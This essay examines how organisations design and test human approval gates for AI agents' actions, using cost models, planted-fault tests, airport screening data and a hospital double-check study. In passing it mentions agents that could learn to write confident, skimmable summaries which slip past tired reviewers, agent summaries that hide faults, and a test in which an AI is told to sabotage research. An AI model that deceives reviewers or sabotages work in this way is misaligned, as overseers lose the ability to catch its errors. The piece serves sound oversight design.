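The rule follows the same logic as sorting by harm. A false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, and there are few enough matches for two people to examine each one. But both people see a face that the system selected for its similarity, so a close lookalike may fool them both. The word "separately" suggests that each person must do their own check. The article doesn't expressly require hiding the first person's answer from the second, but an organisation that wants the full benefit of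 a second check should hide it.

Most coding and payment agents fall outside this rule. The Act's broader oversight duties apply to all high-risk systems. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how the Act divides these duties between the provider, the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

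The provider must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act places this duty on the provider alone, although much of the bias arises from conditions the deployer controls. They also think the duty will be hard to enforce, because bias in a decision is difficult to prove when the right answer is unknown. Awareness may not be enough, since explaining to participants the mistakes people typically make helped only partly in Skitka's flight simulation.

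### Amazon's reported sign-offs

Companies often add approvers soon after something goes wrong, when they know least about whether another approver would have helped. In March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported on an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Treadwell planned to require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

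Amazon publicly denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In that one case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki.

Other reports described a broader policy. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day programme covering about 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to get two people to review their work before making a change. These reports don't necessarily contradict the denial, since a rule for critical systems could apply whether or not the engineer used AI.

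If the reports are right, the two-reviewer rule was a better design than the senior sign-off because it depends on what a change could damage. The sign-off would have depended on the author's rank and tools, and a senior engineer who trusted the same outdated wiki might have approved the same mistake.

Neither rule would necessarily have prevented the worst outage, on 5 March, when Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, according to NDTV. Someone had deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process, according to Amazon's internal documents, and adding a reviewer to that process does not affect changes that skip it.

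Amazon has confirmed that its cloud business made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after a service interruption involving its AI coding tool Kiro. If nobody had to review that access before, the rule added a first check, which usually prevents more harm than a second.

### Dividing up 1,000 actions a day

Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a similar filter that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 actions a day, and the company likewise approves 900 of them automatically and sorts the other 100 by how much harm they could do. The harmful shares in the table below are those that remain after an automated check, and all the table's figures are invented.

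| Group | Actions a day | Harmful share | Average loss from a harmful action | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and easy to undo | 900 | 1 in 1,000 | $50 | $0.05 |
| Harder to undo, limited harm | 90 | 1 in 200 | $2,000 | $10 |
| Irreversible, serious harm | 10 | 1 in 200 | $50,000 | $250 |

Each approver catches 60% of harmful actions and wrongly rejects 6% of harmless ones, as in Yan's experiment. A minute of review costs $2, including the delay. Actions in the first two groups take a minute to review, and a false rejection costs $20, so each review costs about $3.20 in all. The serious actions take 15 minutes to review, and a false rejection costs $100, so each review costs about $36.

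Reviewing a routine action would prevent an average loss of three cents, so routine actions need no human approver. Reviewing an action in the middle group costs $3.20 and prevents a loss of $6, so one approver is worthwhile. A second approver would prevent at most $2.40 more, because the first already prevents most of the harm.

For the serious actions, the first approver costs $36 and prevents an average loss of $150, leaving $100 in losses. A second approver whose misses are independent of the first's prevents another $60, which is worth the same $36 cost. A second approver with high dependence on the first prevents only $30, and a third approver would prevent at most $24, both less than the cost.

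| Policy | Expected loss per day | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human approval | $3,445 | $0 | $3,445 |
| One approver for the 100 riskier actions | $1,405 | $648 | $2,053 |
| The same, plus a highly dependent second approver for the 10 serious actions | $1,105 | $1,008 | $2,113 |
| The same, but with an independent second approver | $805 | $1,008 | $1,813 |
| Two independent approvers for all 100 | $589 | $1,296 | $1,885 |
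| One approver for the 90, three independent approvers for the 10 | $565 | $1,368 | $1,933 |

The cheapest policy uses one approver for 90 actions and two independent approvers for the 10 serious ones. A second approver who mostly repeats the first one's review costs more than the harm they prevent, so for the serious actions the company should choose a second approver with different knowledge and hide the first approver's verdict from them.

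The cheapest policy takes six and a half hours of reviewing a day. Requiring two one-minute approvals for every action would take 33 hours a day. Fitting those approvals into six and a half hours would leave about 12 seconds for each, less than the 16 seconds that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically spent on the shortest prompts.

Changing the invented figures can change the answer. If only 1 in 1,000 of the serious actions were harmful, even the first 15-minute review would cost more than it saved. If the average loss were $500,000, adding a third approver would also save more than it cost, provided that the third approver's misses were independent of the others'. Averages also understate the danger of a loss that the company couldn't survive. They don't account for fraud either, and the risk of fraud alone can justify a second approver for large payments.

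The company can estimate the harmful shares from past incidents and from the requests that approvers rightly refused, though both sources miss some harmful actions. The 60% catch rate comes from Yan's short experiment, so the company should replace it with a rate measured on its own approvers.

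## Testing whether an approval chain works

An organisation can look for rubber-stamping in its approval log, which takes little work but can easily mislead. Planting requests that should be rejected takes more work, but it measures the share that approvers catch.

### Signs of rubber-stamping

| Sign | Worrying pattern | Innocent explanation | How to fake a good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Close to 100% | Nearly all requests are harmless | Refuse a few harmless requests |
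| Time per decision | Falls, or stays the same for complicated requests | Practice, or a clearer screen | Leave the request open |
| Share of requests queried | No questions, even about serious actions | The request already answers them | Ask a stock question |
| How often the second approver overrules the first | Almost never | The first approver missed very little | Refuse a harmless request now and then |

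In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest watching how such signs change. They would worry if reviews got shorter while the approval rate stayed the same, or if an approver didn't ask more questions when the stakes were higher. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to score well on it.

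Even a real change in review time doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers have become more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new screen for checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. People spotted errors faster with the new screen and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Visible effort can also mislead, because reviewers who miss a fault may still appear active in a log. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes faulty without producing an error message. Participants often missed these silent faults while feeling highly confident. Many ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the fault, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

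Disagreement between approvers is hard to interpret because few harmful requests reach the second one. Suppose the operator approves 1,000 requests, two of them harmful, and sends them to the team lead. A lead who judges every request correctly refuses only those two and disagrees with the operator 0.2% of the time. A lead who refuses every fiftieth request without reading any of them disagrees 2% of the time, and so appears stricter.

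Written reasons are more useful than any of these counts. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. A manager can then read a sample and judge whether the overrides made sense.

### How to run a planted test

AI companies already plant faults to test their automated monitors. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has published a comparable test of the staff who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic's 13.6% figure came from hired testers in a disposable environment, not from employees with a real queue.

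*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes an ambitious test in which an AI system is told to sabotage research and the organisation counts how much of the sabotage it detects. The paper rates the test's feasibility as low to moderate, partly because it needs a sealed-off copy of the working environment. An approval gate is easier to test because the testers can write the bad requests themselves and put them in the ordinary queue.

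1. **Write realistic bad actions.** Past incidents and rightly refused requests are good models. For each one, the testers note what is wrong and which information on the approver's screen reveals it. If nothing on the screen does, a miss is the screen's fault.
2. **Make them harmless.** The gate keeps a list of planted requests and never runs them, however many people approve. As a second precaution, the command names a decoy table or account.
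3. **Add unusual but legitimate requests.** These show how often approvers refuse things they should allow.
4. **Insert both kinds rarely and at random times.** Approvers know that the tests exist but not when one will come.
5. **Record each gate separately.** In a sequence, the lead sees only the planted actions that the operator missed. The testers therefore send some others to the lead alone, to learn what the lead catches without an operator in front.
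6. **Tell each approver the result.** The message explains what was wrong and where it showed. The operator's message has to wait until the lead has also decided, or the two may discuss it.

How long this takes depends on how many requests arrive each day. If 2% of requests are planted, a queue of 100 a day will include 100 planted requests after 50 working days. With a queue of ten serious actions a day, that takes 500 working days, or about two years. For rare actions, a special session with many planted requests is more practical, but it will probably overstate the catch rate because people find common targets more easily than rare ones.

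A test can also check whether approvers stand by a refusal. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. At an approval gate, testers could answer a refusal with a confident message, apparently from the agent, that the action is safe.

### Planted weapons at airports

Airports have run tests like this for years, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. In the airport version, called threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. Screeners press a button if they see something suspicious. The system then tells them whether the threat was artificial, and if it was, they examine the bag again without it. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image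 projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe a system that also shows a message when a screener misses an artificial threat.

The largest evaluation, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, covers about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compares the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored higher on planted images also did better in the covert tests, with the odds of finding the real item rising by almost half for each standard deviation increase in score.

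Screeners scored higher on planted images than on the covert tests, where they found 79% of the items. So a screener who catches 90% of planted threats probably catches fewer than 90% of real ones. Planted-image scores are better for comparing screeners, or tracking the same screeners over time, than for estimating how many real threats get through.

Even comparing people takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. Reaching 0.7, enough for a first indication, took about 100 planted images per screener. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score affects someone's job, which took 159 to 324 images, depending on the half-year. Few approvers of serious actions will see that many planted requests.

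Planted images are also supposed to improve detection, by making threats less rare and giving screeners feedback. The average score at this airport rose over the four years, but every screener saw planted images, so there was no comparison group. Better training, more experience or a change in who was hired could explain the rise, and screeners may have learned to recognise images they had seen before. The airport evidence supports using planted tests to measure performance much more than using them to improve it.

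### Objections to planting bad actions

Approvers may feel that their employer is trying to trap them. This worry is reasonable because in the European Union an airport security screener who scores too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work, and some airports reward or penalise screeners by score. An organisation can reduce the distrust by announcing the tests, saying in advance who will see the results, and showing approvers their own. It should judge the chain before individuals, since it will seldom have enough data to judge individuals fairly.

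Unrealistic items are a problem even after years of practice. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. About a third looked wrong, for example because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay where no attacker would hide it. Among threats added to loose items in a tray, 65% looked wrong, compared with 8% of those added to a bag.

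Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might learn to look for flaws in the images instead of weapons. Approvers could similarly learn to recognize planted requests if they all came from an unfamiliar account or arrived at nine in the morning. Testers can ask a colleague outside the chain to pick the planted requests out of a mixed batch. If the colleague can do this without reading the commands, the planted requests need to be more realistic. Testers should also stop using planted requests that everybody catches.

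Approvers who expect tests may also mistake a real danger for a drill. If someone rejects a request to copy the customer database and assumes it was a test, nobody investigates why the agent asked. The gate should therefore show the approver whether the request was real immediately after a rejection.

Planting two requests in every hundred adds only about 2% to the reading, although each serious one may take two people 15 minutes. Writing good planted requests and keeping them fresh will probably take more work than reviewing them.

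### What the second gate adds

Suppose testers plant 100 bad actions. The operator catches 60, and the lead catches 10 of the other 40. The chain's catch rate is 70%. The lead's added catch rate, which is the share of the operator's misses that the lead catches, is 25%.

When the testers send similar actions to the lead alone, the lead catches 60%. Two independent approvers who each catch 60% would stop 84 of the 100. The chain stops fewer, which means the two approvers tend to miss the same actions. The degree of dependence in Yang and Park's formula is 1 − 25/60, or about 58%, slightly worse than "high".

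The lead might have the same blind spots as the operator, or might relax after seeing the operator's approval. To find out which, the testers can have both people review a new set of planted actions in parallel, without seeing each other's verdicts. If the lead still catches only about a quarter of what the operator misses, they share blind spots, and the chain needs a different person or different information. If the lead now catches nearly 60% of what the operator misses, hiding the operator's verdict solves most of the problem.

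Small tests leave a lot of room for chance. If *p* is the share caught out of *n* planted actions, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

| Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 300 of 500 | 60% | 56% to 64% |

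If approvers caught 30 of 50 before a training course and 36 of 50 after it, the improvement could easily be luck. For the lead's 10 of 40, the interval runs from 14% to 40%, which is wide but still well below the 60% that the lead catches alone. The formula treats each planted action as independent evidence, so the true uncertainty is larger if the testers reuse the same five commands.

### Estimating what both approvers missed

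Planted actions show how people handle faults the testers thought of. To estimate how many real faults get through, an organisation can adapt a method for counting animals. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two approvers separately review the same batch of real requests. One finds 30 faults, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second approver found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If that approver also found 60% of all the faults, the 24 are 60% of the total, so the total is

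30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different faults, which leaves about four that neither noticed. Allowing for chance alone, the total could be anywhere from 36 to about 45.

This works only if each approver is no more likely to catch the faults the other caught than the ones the other missed. Suppose the agent's summaries conceal another 20 faults from both approvers. Their lists don't change, so the estimate is still 40, but the true total is 60. The pair appears to have caught 90% of the faults but has caught only 60%. When approvers miss the same faults, their lists overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate is too low, so it is best read as a minimum.

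Approvers with different specialities can cause the opposite error. An operator who looks for technical faults and a finance reviewer who looks for business ones will find few of the same faults, which makes the estimate too high. The method also requires someone to confirm that each reported fault is real. It can't use logs from a sequential chain, because the second approver never sees the actions the first rejected.

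### Measures for repairing a weak gate

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to keep human reviewers effective. They argue that overseeing an agent wears down the skill and attention the job requires. They add that if a company trains its agent on people's approvals, tired approvers may teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Their position paper reports no experiments of its own, and the evidence for the individual measures varies widely.

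| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Plant known errors and act on misses | Airport scores predict covert-test results, but the effect on detection is unclear |
| Rotate reviewers and enforce breaks | Some evidence that attention fades, but little on the best length of a shift |
| Record a view before seeing the AI's | Tested on AI-assisted decisions, not on approvals of agents' actions |
| Train reviewers to expect particular errors | Helped partly in Skitka's flight simulation |
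| Keep reviewers separate from people who gain from an approval | Untested in the bribery experiments, where both officials gained |
| Track whether questions increase with the stakes | New proposal, untested |
| Track whether the agent's style changes as reviewers tire | New proposal, untested |

Airports commonly rotate screeners. EU rules let them inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites a study in which detection of planted images declined after ten minutes when the workload was high. That supports shorter shifts for busy approvers, but the study didn't test whether rotation restores detection. An organisation can test this itself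 by comparing the share of planted items approvers catch early and late in a shift.

Buçinca and colleagues found in a 2021 experiment that making people think before accepting an AI's advice can reduce overreliance. Mitchell and colleagues cite this in support of having approvers record a view first. People may dislike systems that make them think first, so complaints about such a step don't show that it has failed.

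Separating roles is easy to try. If the lead's bonus depends on finishing the database clean-up, the company can move the approval to someone without that bonus. Running a planted test before and after the change would show whether it helps with honest mistakes.

### When to remove a gate

The measured catch rate can be used in the earlier cost calculation. In the invented company, the first approver left an expected loss of $100 per serious action, and a second review cost $36. A lead who catches 25% of what remains saves $25, so the review costs more than it prevents. The review would break even at a catch rate of 36%, which is within the measured rate's interval of 14% to 40%. The company should therefore try to repair the gate and test it again before dropping it, but it should also set a date for deciding so that it doesn't keep a weak gate through repeated attempts to improve it.

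That happened at Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Michigan, which ran at least four projects in five years to get nurses to follow its rule on independent double-checks. Medication errors didn't noticeably fall. According to *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021), staff who examined the process found that the computer locked once a nurse scanned a high-risk medicine and stayed locked until a second nurse signed. Finding that second nurse took 7.5 minutes on average and sometimes 32.

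The children's intensive care unit dropped the mandatory double-check, but nurses could still ask a colleague when they had a question. The error rate for the affected medicines was 1.21% before the change and 0.78% in the year after. The team's fuller study, from 2024, covered 37,968 doses given to 4,417 patients over 40 months. It found no significant difference in reported medication errors, length of stay or deaths, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don’t Do It Again* (2024). A double-check took 9.7 minutes on average, compared with 1.9 minutes for a single check.

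The study is good evidence that one unit could drop the rule without obvious harm, but its design limits what it can show about other places:

- It compared one unit before and after the change, so anything else that changed could have hidden an effect.
- It counted the errors that staff reported. A second nurse is also a second person who might notice and report an error, so removing that nurse could lower the count without making patients safer.
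- The initial trial left out heart patients, chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition.
- Failing to find a difference is weaker than showing that there is none, and deaths are too rare and have too many causes to reveal a modest change in medication errors.

An earlier Australian comparison was too small to settle much. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* reports that a hospital in Victoria recorded four medication errors in seven months of single-checking and five in the same months of the previous year.

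Patient Safety Solutions suspects that technology explains much of the Michigan result, because computers now calculate doses and barcode scanners confirm that the medicine matches the order. But a scanner can't detect an error in the order itself. In one case, a doctor ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10, and the scanner confirmed the patient, the drug and the dose. The nurse became suspicious only after giving the insulin. An automated check on an agent's payment could likewise confirm that the amount matches an invoice without detecting that the invoice is false. Before removing an approver, a company should list what that person checks and find out which of those checks another person or system already does.

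Staff opinion is a poor guide to whether an approval chain works. Many health workers believe strongly in double-checks, and ECRI's *Independent Double Checks* reports that many see them mainly as a way to share responsibility. In Michigan, the share of nurses who favoured single-checking rose from 58% to 91% after a briefing on the evidence, before anything about the work had changed.

A company with an approval gate can run a fairer test than the hospital did. For a few months, its software could randomly assign serious requests to one approval or two, tell the approvers which applies, and plant bad actions in both groups. The comparison would then include any extra care an approver takes when nobody else will check. If one approver catches about as much as two, and the confidence interval rules out a difference large enough to justify the second approval, the company can remove it and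 keep testing the first.

An approval step meant to stop fraud needs a different test. An operator working with the testers would ask the lead to approve a false invoice, and the company would check whether the lead refuses and reports it.
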